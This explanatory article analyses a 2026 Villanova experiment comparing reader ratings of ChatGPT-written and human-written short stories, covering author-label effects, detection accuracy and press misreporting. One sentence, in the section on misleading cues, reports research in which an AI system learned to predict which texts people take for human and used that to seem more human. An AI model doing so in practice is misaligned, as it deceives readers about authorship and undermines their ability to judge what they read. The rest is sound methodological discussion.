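# The 2026 Villanova experiment on ChatGPT-written and human-written short stories

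## What was the experiment, and how was it run?

In August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, in Pennsylvania, published an experiment with 1,682 people. Adults who read a short story by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, rated it as better and more absorbing than other adults rated a short story by a human writer. Readers also gave a story higher ratings when the researchers told them a person had written it, whether or not that was true.

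Their paper, *Bot or not*, is in *Judgment and Decision Making*, a journal that Cambridge University Press publishes for the Society for Judgment and Decision Making and its European counterpart. Weisberg, a psychologist, is the senior author. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), an earlier paper in the journal, examined how people judge persuasive writing by generative AI, by human experts and by the two together. The fiction study drew far more attention. The Guardian covered it on 5 August, and the German news agency dpa released a report the next day, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). In December, the American public radio program Marketplace covered the study in *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), alongside recent cases of authors who lost publishing deals, or whose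 books disappeared from shelves, after someone accused them of using AI.

Those cases show why the beliefs of readers and publishers deserve study apart from the writing itself, since suspicion about an author can hurt a book even when its text stays the same. One question is whether readers find ChatGPT's stories better or worse as stories. Another is whether the same story fares differently once readers think a machine wrote it. Ordinary reading can't settle either question, because someone who knowingly buys a novel by ChatGPT and dislikes it may be reacting to the prose or to knowing that ChatGPT wrote it.

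### Two authors and two labels

Sears and Weisberg used a crossed design, which varies two things at once and tests every combination, to separate the effect of a story's actual author from the effect of its author label. The actual author was either a person or ChatGPT. The author label was what the researchers told readers about who wrote the story. This produced four groups of readers, two of which were given a false label.

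This table illustrates the arithmetic with invented marks on an imaginary scale from 0 to 100. The marks are unrelated to the real results.

| | Readers told "a person wrote this" | Readers told "ChatGPT wrote this" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT really wrote it | 68 (false label) | 60 (true label) |
| A person really wrote it | 62 (true label) | 54 (false label) |

The text effect is the difference between the row averages. ChatGPT's stories average 64 and the human stories 58, so the text effect is 6 points in ChatGPT's favour. Each row is averaged over labels rather than readers, which gives the two labels equal weight, so the labels affect both rows equally. The label penalty is the drop in ratings when the same text is said to be by AI rather than by a person. It is the difference between the column averages, which are 65 for the human label and 57 for the AI label, a penalty of 8 points.

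The researchers needed groups with false labels to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. With only true labels, ChatGPT's stories in this invented case would score 60 and the human stories 62, which would wrongly suggest that people write slightly better stories than ChatGPT. The 2-point human lead is the 8-point label penalty minus the 6-point text effect.

They also make it possible to check whether the size of the label penalty depends on the text. In the table, the penalty is 8 points for both ChatGPT's stories and the human ones. If it were 12 for one and 8 for the other, statisticians would call the 4-point gap an interaction. The average penalty alone would not reveal that gap.

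The experiment depends on assigning readers to groups at random. Otherwise, people who like AI might choose the stories labelled as ChatGPT's, while people who like difficult prose might choose the human ones, and any difference in ratings could come from the readers themselves. Random assignment spreads AI enthusiasts, literary readers and bored readers roughly equally across all four groups. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in the text and the label. The likely size of those chance differences can be calculated, and it shrinks as the number of readers grows.

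In two earlier experiments, with 325 and 489 people, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) also told readers that an AI had written a story. The second experiment also compared contemporary fiction with science fiction. Both experiments varied what readers were told about the author, but they didn't vary who had actually written the story, as the Villanova experiment did. Their design isolates the effect of the label but can't show whether an AI's stories are any good.

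According to the abstract of Sears and Weisberg's preprint, half the readers were told that a human had written their story and half that ChatGPT had. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 (Beijing News) reported in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) that half were told the truth about the author and half the opposite. Together, these accounts imply that half the readers of the ChatGPT stories were told that ChatGPT had written them and half that a human had, with the same even split among readers of the human stories. If equal numbers of readers were also given ChatGPT and human stories, each of the four combinations of author and label would have had about 420 readers.

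Every reader in this first study was given a label saying that the story was by ChatGPT or by a human, so there was no blind group. Press accounts miss this. Beijing News describes the true and false labels, then says a few paragraphs later that readers gave ChatGPT's stories higher marks "in blind reading". The text effect is an average over readers who had been told one thing or the other, whether or not they believed it. Without unlabelled readers, there is also no way to tell whether the word "ChatGPT" lowers ratings or the word "human" raises them. "Label penalty" therefore refers only to the difference between ratings under the two labels.

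In *Study: AI-generated stories rated better quality than human-written ones*, a discussion on the forum of the writing-software company Literature & Latte, one participant objected that telling readers about the author, correctly or not, invites bias. The experimenters wanted it to, because that bias was one of the two things they set out to measure. The objection is stronger against a careless reading of the text effect, which is an average over two labels, half of them false, and so doesn't describe the conditions under which people buy books.

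Some readers presumably also didn't believe the label they were given. A sceptic who is told "ChatGPT" but suspects a human author will rate the story much as a reader with the other label would. Sceptics therefore reduce the difference in ratings between the two labels, and if there were many, the measured label penalty understates the effect of sincere belief. The abstract and the press coverage don't state whether Sears and Weisberg asked readers afterwards if they had believed the label, or exactly when readers learned of it. Readers knew the label before they gave their ratings, but timing matters because a label can change how someone reads a story only if they see it before they finish. After that, it can change only how they judge what they have read.

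### One story for each reader

The experiment used six stories, and each participant read one of them. The fullest press account of the published version, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, makes this clear, and it agrees with the preprint's abstract, in which participants read either a human-written or an AI-generated story. *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, reports that all 1,682 participants read six stories, but this almost certainly confuses the total number of stories with the number each participant read.

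If Il Foglio were right, it would affect how the ratings could be compared. People who read six stories can compare them, and a researcher can subtract one of a person's ratings from another, which removes the effect of some people rating more generously than others. If each person reads only one story, those differences have to average out across groups, which takes many readers.

Giving each reader only one story and one label also has an advantage, because it makes the purpose of the experiment harder to guess. Someone who reads two stories with different labels can work it out quite quickly, and may then give the answer that seems fair or expected.

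No reader in Study 1 chose between a ChatGPT story and a human story, so the readers did not express a preference in the everyday sense. Reports that readers "prefer" AI fiction are based on a difference in average ratings between people who read ChatGPT stories and other people who read human ones.

### The stories

The experiment used six stories in three pairs. Each pair had one story by a human author and one by ChatGPT, on a similar theme. Matching the themes was sensible because if the human stories had been about grief and ChatGPT's about dogs, a difference in ratings might have reflected only readers' preference for one subject.

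The preprint's abstract and the news reports omit the three human-written stories' titles and authors, the length of all six stories, the version of ChatGPT, and the instructions it received. Each of these details could change what the result means.

"Human-written" could mean written by prize-winning professionals, competent amateurs or people paid a few dollars a page, and a win over one of these groups is weak evidence about the others. Fame matters too, since readers who recognise a well-known story won't believe a label crediting it to ChatGPT. Readers may also prefer a story because it is longer and fuller, or because it is over sooner, so a mismatch in length within the pairs would show up as a text effect. The version of ChatGPT matters because OpenAI keeps replacing the model underlying the product. Since a preprint came before the journal article, the model behind these three stories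 was probably no longer the newest when newspapers reported the result.

The biggest missing detail is what ChatGPT was given to work from. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes stories that ChatGPT generated "around comparable themes", which suggests that it was given only a theme, in a prompt such as "write a short story about a daughter who comes home". Beijing News, which worked from English-language reports, describes ChatGPT's three stories as versions generated from the three human ones, which would mean that ChatGPT was given the human stories.

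Weisberg's comment to the press leaves unclear whether ChatGPT rewrote the human stories or was given only their themes. As reproduced in an online exchange between naught101 and other readers, Weisberg said that "the AI versions of our stories usually stated their themes explicitly". "Versions" could mean rewritings, but it could equally be a loose term for the ChatGPT story in each pair. The Chinese report may well rest only on this phrase, or on an imprecise translation of an English sentence about similar themes, so the theme-only account seems slightly more likely.

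The meaning of the ratings depends on whether ChatGPT worked from a theme or from the human story. If it worked from a theme, it invented its own characters and events, and the ratings compare two complete pieces of storytelling. If it worked from the human story, a person had already done the inventing, and ChatGPT's task was closer to editing or adapting. A higher rating would then show that readers like how ChatGPT tells a story, but not whether it can come up with one.

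### What the readers rated

Readers judged the stories on quality and absorption. Some reports add a third measure, "engaging", but Sears and Weisberg refer to "both measures" in the abstract, so "engaging" is probably a journalist's synonym for absorption.

Quality means how good readers thought a story was. Absorption corresponds to what psychologists of reading call transportation, a reader's sense of being carried into a story. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire that asks people how well a set of statements applies to them, then combine the answers into a score. Beijing News reports that the Villanova readers rated their attention, putting themselves in the story, emotional involvement and mental imagery. It presents these as components of quality, which seems to be a mistake, because they closely match transportation. Messingschlager and Appel also measured transportation, so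 at least in this respect the two teams' label results concern the same kind of experience.

The two measures can differ. A thriller may grip someone who would never call it good, and plenty of people admire novels they had to push themselves through. Asking about both guards against a result that depends on what readers take "quality" to mean. But both rely on what people report about themselves just after reading, so a reader's belief that machines can't write could affect the answers. Measures such as reading time, or whether the person would have kept reading unpaid, are harder to bias in this way, but accounts of the study don't mention them.

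Those accounts also omit the wording of the questions and the number of points on each scale, which makes the percentages that some newspapers printed hard to interpret. "Eight per cent more engaging" might mean eight per cent of the average score or of the length of the scale, and those are different amounts on a scale that starts at 1.

The researchers also recorded readers' attitudes to AI. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, readers with a more positive view of AI judged stories with the AI label more favorably. Unlike the texts and labels, these attitudes were not randomly assigned. They are linked to age, schooling and other differences between readers, so this finding is a correlation and weaker evidence than the rest.

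### Who took part

All the participants came through Prolific, an online service where researchers pay adults to take part in studies. People on Prolific are used to questionnaires and read what they are given because they are paid to. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the four groups, since they were all made up of the same sort of people, but it makes the results hard to generalize to all readers, and harder still to people who buy short fiction for pleasure.

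The large sample is a strength. If the two halves were equal, each main effect rests on comparing about 841 people with 841 others, which gives a margin of error of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction (the standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings from one reader to another). A text effect much larger than that is unlikely to be due to chance in which readers got which story. An interaction is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, each measured on half the readers, so its margin is twice as wide, about a fifth of a standard deviation. An experiment of this size could therefore establish both main effects and still miss a modest difference between the label penalty for ChatGPT's stories and the one for human stories. These margins account for chance in the choice of readers, but not in the choice of the six stories.

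The abstract of Sears and Weisberg's *Bot or not* preprint gives a sample of 1,498 for Study 1. The published version gives 1,682, an increase of 184, or 12%, while the figure for the other two studies is 905 in both versions. Sears and Weisberg may have recruited more people for Study 1, perhaps because a reviewer asked for it. Or they may have changed their rule for excluding participants. Online studies commonly drop people who fail an attention check or finish impossibly fast, and a looser rule would bring some of them back. The news reports don't explain the change.

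The 184 extra readers probably make little difference to the result. In the preprint, ChatGPT's stories already scored higher on both measures, and the two kinds of story taken together scored higher under a human label. The additional readers narrow the margins of error by only about 6%. Whatever the reason for the change, it would be useful to see the exclusion rule, because random assignment only makes the groups alike at the start. If more people then give up on one kind of story than on the other, or fail the checks after reading it, the remaining groups are not quite alike, and part of the text effect could come from differences in who stayed.

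The abstract and the coverage also don't mention whether the study was preregistered, meaning that Sears and Weisberg filed a dated public plan before collecting data, stating which comparisons they would make and whom they would exclude. With two measures, two main effects, an interaction and some questions about attitudes, they had a fair number of comparisons to choose from when deciding which to emphasize. A plan would show that they made that choice in advance. This is only a slight worry for the two main effects, which are obvious things to test in a crossed design, but a greater one for the findings about attitudes.

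Studies 2 and 3 had different participants and a different task. In these studies, 905 adults each read a human-written story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. Overall, they did no better than chance. Together with the 1,682 participants in Study 1, they make a total of 2,587, which is the source of the "more than 2,500 participants" in some reports. Beijing News cites a headline saying that all 2,587 rated the stories, but the comparison of ratings uses only Study 1. The opposite mistake is just as common. The Star says that "near-2,000" people failed to tell the two kinds of story apart, and Self-Publishing Advice, a site for independent authors, says that the 1,600-odd readers in Study 1 each read a story and then guessed who wrote it. In fact, the researchers told each of those readers who had written the story, either truthfully or falsely.

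## Did telling readers the author reverse their preference?

Naming the author did not reverse readers' preference, based on the reported figures. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, an article on the technology site Digital Trends, said that readers often gave the AI versions higher marks, "at least until they learned who actually wrote them". Other outlets made much the same claim. For that to be right, the label penalty would have to be bigger than the text effect, so that honestly labelled ChatGPT stories rated below the human ones. By the published percentages, the penalty was about half the text effect.

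### How large were the two effects?

According to Il Foglio, readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher than the human-written ones on quality and 8% higher on engagement, and ratings rose by a further 3% when readers believed that a person was the author. The abstract of *Bot or not* also reports both effects on both measures.

The abstract and the press accounts give no average ratings for the four groups, no test statistics and no standardised effect sizes, so judging the size of the effects depends heavily on those three percentages. Il Foglio compares ChatGPT's stories with "those written by humans", so the base is probably the human stories' average rating. If that average was 4.5 on a 7-point scale, a 6% lead would put ChatGPT's stories at about 4.8.

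The 3% could be the penalty an AI label brings to ChatGPT's stories alone, or the average penalty across all six stories. Il Foglio describes it as a gain for ChatGPT's stories when they're labelled as human-written, whereas the abstract describes the label's effect on stories in general. The newspaper also doesn't say whether the figure is for quality, engagement or both.

All of these differences are modest. In *Know Your Author* (2026), another experiment on author labels and short fiction, the standard deviation of readers' ratings was about 30% of the average rating. If the Villanova readers varied as much, the ChatGPT stories' 6% lead is about a fifth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen reader of a ChatGPT story would then have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of a human story about 55 times in 100. For the 3% difference between labels, the figure is about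 53 in 100. Many people who read a human story with an AI label must have liked it more than other people liked a ChatGPT story with a human label.

### Comparing the four groups

The percentages imply a relative rating for each group if we assume that an AI label lowers ratings by the same number of points for both kinds of story. If a human story with an AI label is rated 100, one with a human label is rated 103. A ChatGPT story is rated 106 with an AI label and 109 with a human label.

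The table shows those figures beside a second case with an interaction, in which the AI label hurts ChatGPT's stories more than the human-written ones. Both columns are calculated from the reported percentages for quality, and neither shows the group averages that Sears and Weisberg measured.

| Actual author | Author label | Penalty of 3 for both kinds of story | Penalty of 5 for ChatGPT's stories, 1 for human ones |
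|---|---|---|---|
| Person | AI (false) | 100 | 100 |
| Person | Human (true) | 103 | 101 |
| ChatGPT | AI (true) | 106 | 104 |
| ChatGPT | Human (false) | 109 | 109 |

When the stories are labeled correctly, ChatGPT leads 106 to 103 in the first case. For engagement, where the text effect is 8%, the same calculation gives 108 to 103, assuming the 3% applies there too.

In the second case, the label penalty is five times as large for ChatGPT's stories as for human stories, but the lead under honest labels is still 3 points, at 104 to 101. It stays the same because the gap between the two honestly labelled groups always equals the text effect minus the average label penalty, however unevenly the penalty is divided between the two kinds of story. The same was true in the earlier table of invented marks.

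The headline can be checked this way without knowing whether there was an interaction, which neither the abstract nor the press coverage mentions. An abstract would probably mention one large enough to change the conclusion, but the study could easily have missed a modest one.

The 3% may, however, be the penalty for ChatGPT's stories alone, in which case the average penalty could be larger. For honestly labelled human stories to match ChatGPT's on quality, the average would have to reach 6 points. The AI label would then have to lower ratings of human stories by 9 points, three times its effect on ChatGPT's. That would be a strange result, and somebody would probably have reported it.

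Chance is a more serious problem. If the groups were equal in size, each honestly labelled group had about 420 readers. With the spread of ratings assumed above, the margin of error on the difference between two of these groups is about 4 points. ChatGPT's measured 3-point lead on quality is therefore consistent with a true difference between a 1-point human lead and a 7-point ChatGPT lead. On engagement, the result is consistent with a ChatGPT lead of about 1 to 9 points.

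These margins may be slightly too wide, because Sears and Weisberg's readers probably varied a bit less than those in *Know Your Author*. If they had varied as much, the label penalty would be 3 points with a margin of 3, which is borderline, yet Sears and Weisberg report it as a finding on both measures. But the margins don't allow for the small number of stories, which would widen them. There is no sign of a reversal, and if there was one among readers like these, it was tiny. Still, the figures don't establish that ChatGPT's stories keep a lead on quality under honest labels.

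Readers gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's stories when these were labelled as human-written, according to a Cambridge University Press statement quoted in The Star. Adding the effect of who wrote the story to the effect of the label would produce this result, so it need not be a separate finding. In the first case in the table, these readers' ratings are 6 points higher than those of readers who had a human story with its true label. Three of those points would remain if the ChatGPT story were labelled correctly, and the false label adds the other three.

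### What the headline runs together

"Readers preferred ChatGPT until told" combines several claims, and the experiment bears on each of them differently.

Because the labels were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that an AI label lowers ratings, at least compared with a human label. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that stories did better when readers believed a person had written them, "regardless of their actual origin", so the AI label lowered ratings for human-written stories too.

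The ChatGPT label could lower a story's ratings without reversing readers' preference. The headline is true only if ChatGPT's stories scored below human stories when both were correctly labelled. The experiment can test this because two of the four groups saw true labels, and the reported figures lean in favour of ChatGPT's stories.

The word "until" is also a problem because it implies that readers liked a story, learned that ChatGPT wrote it and then changed their minds. In Study 1, each reader had one label and gave one set of ratings, so there was no earlier opinion to reverse. The label penalty is a difference between people with different labels. Half the readers also had a false label, so they didn't learn "who actually wrote them". An experiment on changes of mind would collect ratings, reveal the author and then ask the same people to rate the story again. The result could well differ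 from the Villanova one, because people who have just praised a story may be reluctant to take it back, or may feel tricked and lower their ratings more.

The first half of the headline, that readers who know nothing about the author prefer ChatGPT, has no direct support because Study 1 had no unlabelled group. It is probably still true of these six stories. Readers without a label presumably guess who wrote a story, or lean one way. If they then rate it as they would under the matching label, ChatGPT's lead is smallest when every reader guesses correctly, which is equivalent to honest labelling, at 3 points (106 to 103). It is largest when every reader guesses wrongly, at 9 points (109 to 100). If readers are as likely to credit a ChatGPT story to a person as a human-written one, the lead is 6. On the reported figures, ChatGPT should therefore be ahead on quality in a blind rating whatever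 readers guess, subject to the same margins of error as before.

Treating the average of the two labelled groups as a blind rating assumes that unlabelled readers behave like a mixture of the two, and this assumption is weak. In *Know Your Author*, readers with no label gave an average rating of 4.37, lower than with an AI label (4.52) or a human label (4.72). A mixture should fall between those two. None of the differences was statistically significant, so this could be noise, but it is a reason not to rely on the average. Even so, a missing label wouldn't change ChatGPT's lead if it lowered every story's rating by the same amount.

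Porter and Machery did include such a group in an experiment with poems. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a paper on how people judge AI-generated art, describes and reanalyses that experiment. Some readers saw each poem under a named poet, some saw it credited to an AI program, and 230 saw no author. Even those 230 had reason to think about authorship, because the consent page said that the study was about perceptions of authorship in poetry, and after rating each poem they had to say whether a human or an AI had produced it. Blind ratings in an experiment like this come from people who are looking for signs of AI, which may not be how they read a magazine.

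### Readers who like AI and readers who don't

The 3% is an average across people with very different feelings about AI, and those who liked AI judged AI-labelled stories more favourably than sceptics did. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East doesn't report the size of this difference, but it could matter a good deal, because the headline may be true of some readers but false of the average one.

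Suppose three quarters of readers don't care about the label and the other quarter take 12 points off any story labelled as AI-written. The average penalty is then 3 points, as reported. If the 6-point text effect is the same for everyone, then with honest labels the first group rates ChatGPT stories 6 points above human ones and the second rates them 6 points below, so the label reverses the second group's preference. The one-quarter share and the 12-point penalty are invented, and real attitudes presumably vary more smoothly, but any reader whose label penalty exceeds the text effect will rate the human stories higher when the labels are honest.

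The average penalty therefore depends on who is in the sample. An audience with more sceptics than the Prolific sample could show a reversal with the same six stories and labels. A more enthusiastic audience might show no penalty, or even a bonus for the AI label.

The press account omits how enthusiasts and sceptics rated human-labelled stories, which would help to show how far to trust this result. Enthusiasts may rate AI-labelled stories higher because they don't hold the label against them, or because they rate everything higher. The label is the likely reason if the two groups rate human-labelled stories similarly and differ only on AI-labelled ones, but not if enthusiasts rate both higher by the same amount.

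The order of the questions also matters. Someone who enjoys a story and believes ChatGPT wrote it may briefly think better of AI. If the attitude questions came after the story, some of the link between attitudes and ratings could arise because enjoying the story improved readers' attitudes. Asking about AI first avoids this but gets readers thinking about AI before they start the story.

### How news reports described the result

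Several outlets reported the result both correctly and incorrectly, often in the same article. Mehrotra's headline, that readers rate AI-written stories higher but still trust the "human" label more, is a fair summary of both effects, but the incorrect "until they learned" line appears just below it.

Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, made the same mistake the other way round by writing in the headline that ChatGPT beat people "only while readers did not know the author". The summary line is accurate in stating that readers thought AI texts better and more engaging, especially when the label wrongly credited them to a person. That wording allows ChatGPT's stories to lead under either label, which the headline's "only" rules out.

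Губайловский's *Люди предпочитают рассказы, написанные ИИ*, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, says in its headline that people prefer stories by AI, especially when told that a person wrote them.

The Polish site Geekweek Interia presented the average over two labels as a blind rating. The summary of its article, *Wpadliśmy w pułapkę. Wolimy historie pisane przez AI niż przez ludzi*, says that adults rate AI stories above human ones if they don't know the author. Il Foglio likewise refers to "unwitting readers", though its article later explains that every participant had a label, true or false. Holloway's summary for Self-Publishing Advice, *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, similarly says that participants rated ChatGPT's stories higher without being able to tell which was which.

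The headline of Talker News' *Did a robot write that?* (2026) is wrong in a different way in claiming that "people prefer AI authors". Readers in the experiment did rate ChatGPT's writing more highly than the human writing, but they gave the same text higher ratings when they thought its author was human.

*La paradoja de la escritura con IA*, from the Spanish marketing site Reason Why, is closer. Its headline says that AI writing pleases readers more than human writing but loses value when its authorship is revealed. AI writing could lose value and still be preferred, so the headline describes a penalty without claiming a reversal. The summary line sensibly refers to what readers believed about the author rather than what they discovered.

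Some outlets interpreted the two effects as a conflict between what people enjoy and what they would like to enjoy. Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) makes this contrast in its title, and Rhein-Zeitung's *ChatGPT schreibt für viele die fesselnderen Kurzgeschichten* (2026) describes a gap between readers' actual enjoyment and the preferences they wish they had. That may be true of some people, but it treats the text effect as honest enjoyment and the label penalty as a kind of pretence. The ratings don't support that division, because readers who saw an AI label reported less absorption and also rated the story's quality lower.

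## Could readers tell which story ChatGPT wrote?

Most readers couldn't tell which story ChatGPT wrote, and in one of the two studies that tested this, they did worse than chance. In Study 1, Sears and Weisberg had told readers whether ChatGPT or a person wrote a story. In Studies 2 and 3, they asked readers instead.

Each of the 905 participants read one pair of stories. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they picked the story they thought a person had written. About 40% were right in one study and 52% in the other. Il Foglio reports the lower figure as 39%, probably because of rounding.

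The abstract of *Bot or not* describes the task slightly differently, saying that participants guessed the origin of each story, but chance accuracy was almost certainly 50%. If people had judged the two stories separately and been counted as correct only when both answers were right, random guessing would have given 25%. A score of 40% would then have been well above chance, and Sears and Weisberg would probably not have concluded that readers did no better than chance.

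Some people call nearly every story human and others suspect a machine everywhere. These habits are hard to separate from skill when readers judge single stories, but a reader can't use either habit to choose between two. Pairs should also be easier to judge. On the standard statistical model of such judgements, someone who is right about 60% of single stories should be right about 64% of pairs. The Villanova readers had help that magazine readers don't get, because they knew that ChatGPT had written one of the two stories and could compare it with the other.

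### Worse than guessing

Readers who can't tell which story ChatGPT wrote will still guess correctly about half the time. The dpa report in The Star overlooks this when it says that only four in ten participants could correctly identify the chatbot's stories, which sounds as if those four had the skill and the other six lacked it. A score of 40% is lower than guessing would produce, so something other than ignorance must explain it.

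If each study had about 450 people and everyone guessed, around 225 would be right on average. The standard error, which measures how much that result would typically vary by chance, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 450, or about 2.4 percentage points. A score of 52% is less than one standard error above the 50% expected from guessing, so it is consistent with guessing. A score of 40%, or 180 right answers, is more than four standard errors below 50%. A group of 450 guessers would do that badly less than once in 50,000 attempts.

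The abstract and the press accounts don't say how the 905 participants were split between the two studies, but it hardly matters here. Luck could plausibly explain the 40% result only if that study had fewer than about 100 people, which would leave more than 800 in the other.

So at least some readers in the 40% study noticed a difference between the two stories and misinterpreted it, rather than guessing. Reversing every answer would have made 60% of the answers correct. Since there were only two stories, the 60% of readers who answered wrongly credited ChatGPT's story to a person and the person's story to ChatGPT.

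Accuracy in one of the two studies was 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The abstract's phrase "no better than chance" is true of both studies, but most people will take it to mean "about the same as chance". If the studies were equal in size, pooling them would give an accuracy of about 46% with a standard error of 1.7 points, which is still somewhat below chance.

Pooling also hides how different the two results are. The 12-point gap between them is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to come from chance differences in who took part. Sears and Weisberg must have changed something, perhaps the stories or the instructions, but neither the abstract nor the coverage identifies it. Knowing what moved readers from wrong to undecided would teach us more about how people spot AI writing than either percentage does.

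Like the margins of error for Study 1, these calculations don't account for chance in which stories were chosen. For example, if 150 readers judged each of three story pairs and scored 50% on two pairs and 20% on the third, the average would be 40%, but the whole effect would come from one human story that happened to look machine-made. The 40% is therefore strong evidence that these stories misled these readers, but much weaker evidence that people generally mistake ChatGPT's fiction for human work and human fiction for ChatGPT's.

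### What might have misled them

According to The Star, Weisberg's explanation is that people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience. People who believe this will tend to credit the story they think is better to the human. But readers in Study 1 rated ChatGPT's stories higher. If readers in the guessing studies had similar tastes and assumed the better story was human, they would have guessed wrong more often than not.

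If readers always attributed the story they liked better to a person, their error would also be about the right size. On the earlier assumption about how widely ratings vary, a random reader of a ChatGPT story gives a higher quality rating than a random reader of a human one about 55% of the time, so readers following this rule would be right about 45% of the time. The figure should be lower when the same person reads both stories, because a reader's generosity or harshness affects both ratings alike, which makes the difference between the stories clearer. If half the variance in ratings comes from how generous or harsh readers are, the rule gives 42% when readers go by quality and just under 40% when they go by absorption.

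This close fit may be misleading, because the spread of ratings comes from a different experiment and the share due to generosity is a guess. If readers followed this rule, accuracy should also have fallen below 50% in the other study, unless ChatGPT's stories had a smaller lead there. Researchers could easily test the idea by asking each reader which story they liked better and checking whether that preference predicted their guess about the author.

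Other misleading cues have nothing to do with quality. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI described six experiments, first released in 2022, by a team that included the Stanford communication researcher Jeff Hancock. Across the experiments, the team asked 4,600 people whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. People took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but these were poor guides. Participants were seldom more accurate than chance, though they tended to agree with one another.

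The agreement suggests that readers were not guessing at random. If they share a rule, their accuracy depends on which texts fit it. Most readers are right when the human story in a pair has the features they associate with human writing, and wrong when ChatGPT's story has them. Over a large and varied set of texts, the right and wrong answers roughly cancel, so accuracy is near 50% even though hardly anyone is choosing at random. Over a handful of stories they may not cancel, which could explain how one laboratory obtained both 40% and 52%.

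Hancock's team also showed that an AI system could predict which texts people would take for human and use those predictions to seem more human, which makes readers' shared rules of thumb unreliable. Lancaster University's *Text editions*, which describes a dataset of people's guesses about authorship, similarly distinguishes cues that seem revealing from cues that actually separate human and AI writing. Polish, repetition and formulaic structure all occur in human writing, and a user can ask a model to avoid them, so a reader may have a sensible reason for a wrong answer. In an informal test by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025), readers also shared strong instincts that were no more accurate than a coin toss.

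These guesses also narrow the earlier estimate of ChatGPT's lead in a blind rating. Its lead on quality would be between 6 and 7 points if readers who saw no label guessed as in the 40% study, and just under 6 if they guessed as in the other study. This assumes that people guess about a single story much as they do about a pair, which is doubtful, but the estimate changes little across the range of accuracy that Sears and Weisberg found.

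### Who guessed better

Participants who rated themselves as more expert with AI guessed more accurately, but those who rated themselves as more expert in fiction did not. Il Foglio reports a stronger claim from Weisberg, that people with a literary background were less accurate. The abstract reports only that literary expertise had no positive correlation with correct answers, which leaves open whether the correlation was negative. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East likewise reports only that familiarity with fiction didn't help.

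Knowing a lot about fiction doesn't help readers judge whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a story, because the task requires knowing how both write. A devoted reader of short stories has seen thousands of pages by people but perhaps none by ChatGPT, and may have only a stereotype of machine prose to compare them with. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day has seen plenty of both, and usually knows which is which.

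The correlation between AI expertise and accuracy doesn't mean that people who knew AI were good at the task. In the study with 40% overall accuracy, the more expert half could have scored 45% and the less expert half 35%. Expertise would then correlate with accuracy, but the more expert half would still have done worse than the 50% expected by chance.

The abstract doesn't give the size of the correlation, but the sample size sets a rough minimum. If 450 people were split into a more expert half and a less expert half, a gap in accuracy smaller than about 9 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With all 905 people, the threshold is between 6 and 7 points. If the correlation passed the usual statistical test, the real gap was probably at least about that large, though studies that only just detect an effect tend to exaggerate it.

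The experiment could also find only limited correlations with skill, because each reader judged just one pair of stories. A single answer is a very crude measure of skill, since people with none are right half the time. If a tenth of the readers could always tell and the rest guessed, the correlation between having that ability and answering correctly would be only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. A small correlation in this experiment is therefore compatible with a few readers being very good at identifying ChatGPT's story.

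Participants rated their own expertise with AI, so those who called themselves experts may use it constantly or may just be confident. They may also be younger or more used to online studies, and either could explain some of their advantage. Weisberg suggests that better AI literacy could help people deal with the growing amount of AI writing. That is plausible, but nobody in these studies received any training, so the studies can't show that it would improve people's guesses.

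Better evidence on training comes from a University of Pennsylvania team led by the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch. In what the university's engineering school called the largest human study of AI detection, the team found that people can learn to spot machine-generated text. The study used much weaker models than today's, so the particular mistakes participants learned to look for may be little help now. But the finding makes it more likely that experience improves detection, and isn't just something that good detectors happen to have.

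### Poor crowds and good experts

Results from other kinds of text are mixed. In another 2026 experiment, 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts, some of them written by six language models. On average they couldn't reliably tell machine from human writing, even when the text came from a fairly small model that anyone can download. People who reported more expertise in the subject tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35. This differs from the Villanova result for fiction, perhaps because people who know a subject can catch factual errors in a news story, and fiction has fewer facts to check.

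The news study concluded that people can't reliably tell AI-written texts from human-written ones. Given the size of the expertise correlation, this holds for the average participant but is doubtful for the best ones. Accuracy also dropped after about 30 texts in a row, which the study attributed to tiredness. The average participant judged only about two texts, so that finding must rest on the few who judged many more.

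People do better with some other material. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and judged whether a person or a language model had written each one. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%. Average accuracy depends on the texts, so failing to spot AI writing among three or six short stories doesn't mean people would fail with every kind of prose.

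Jenna Russell and colleagues reported the most striking success in a 2025 study of people who often used ChatGPT for writing. Five of them read 300 non-fiction articles, and their majority verdict on whether AI wrote each one was wrong only once. Sears and Weisberg's participants did much worse, performing at or below chance.

The two findings are compatible, because an average can hide a small group of experts. Suppose one reader in 20 is right 95% of the time and everyone else guesses. The overall score is then about 52%, which matches what Sears and Weisberg found in the study where readers scored higher. The same experts could also have been present in the study where readers scored 40%, if the others were right about 37% of the time.

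Russell's task also made skill easier to detect. Her readers were selected, had a lot of practice, and each judged many texts, whereas Sears and Weisberg recruited adults from Prolific with little selection. Majority voting helped too. If five readers make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99% of the time when each reader is right 90% of the time, but only 32% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

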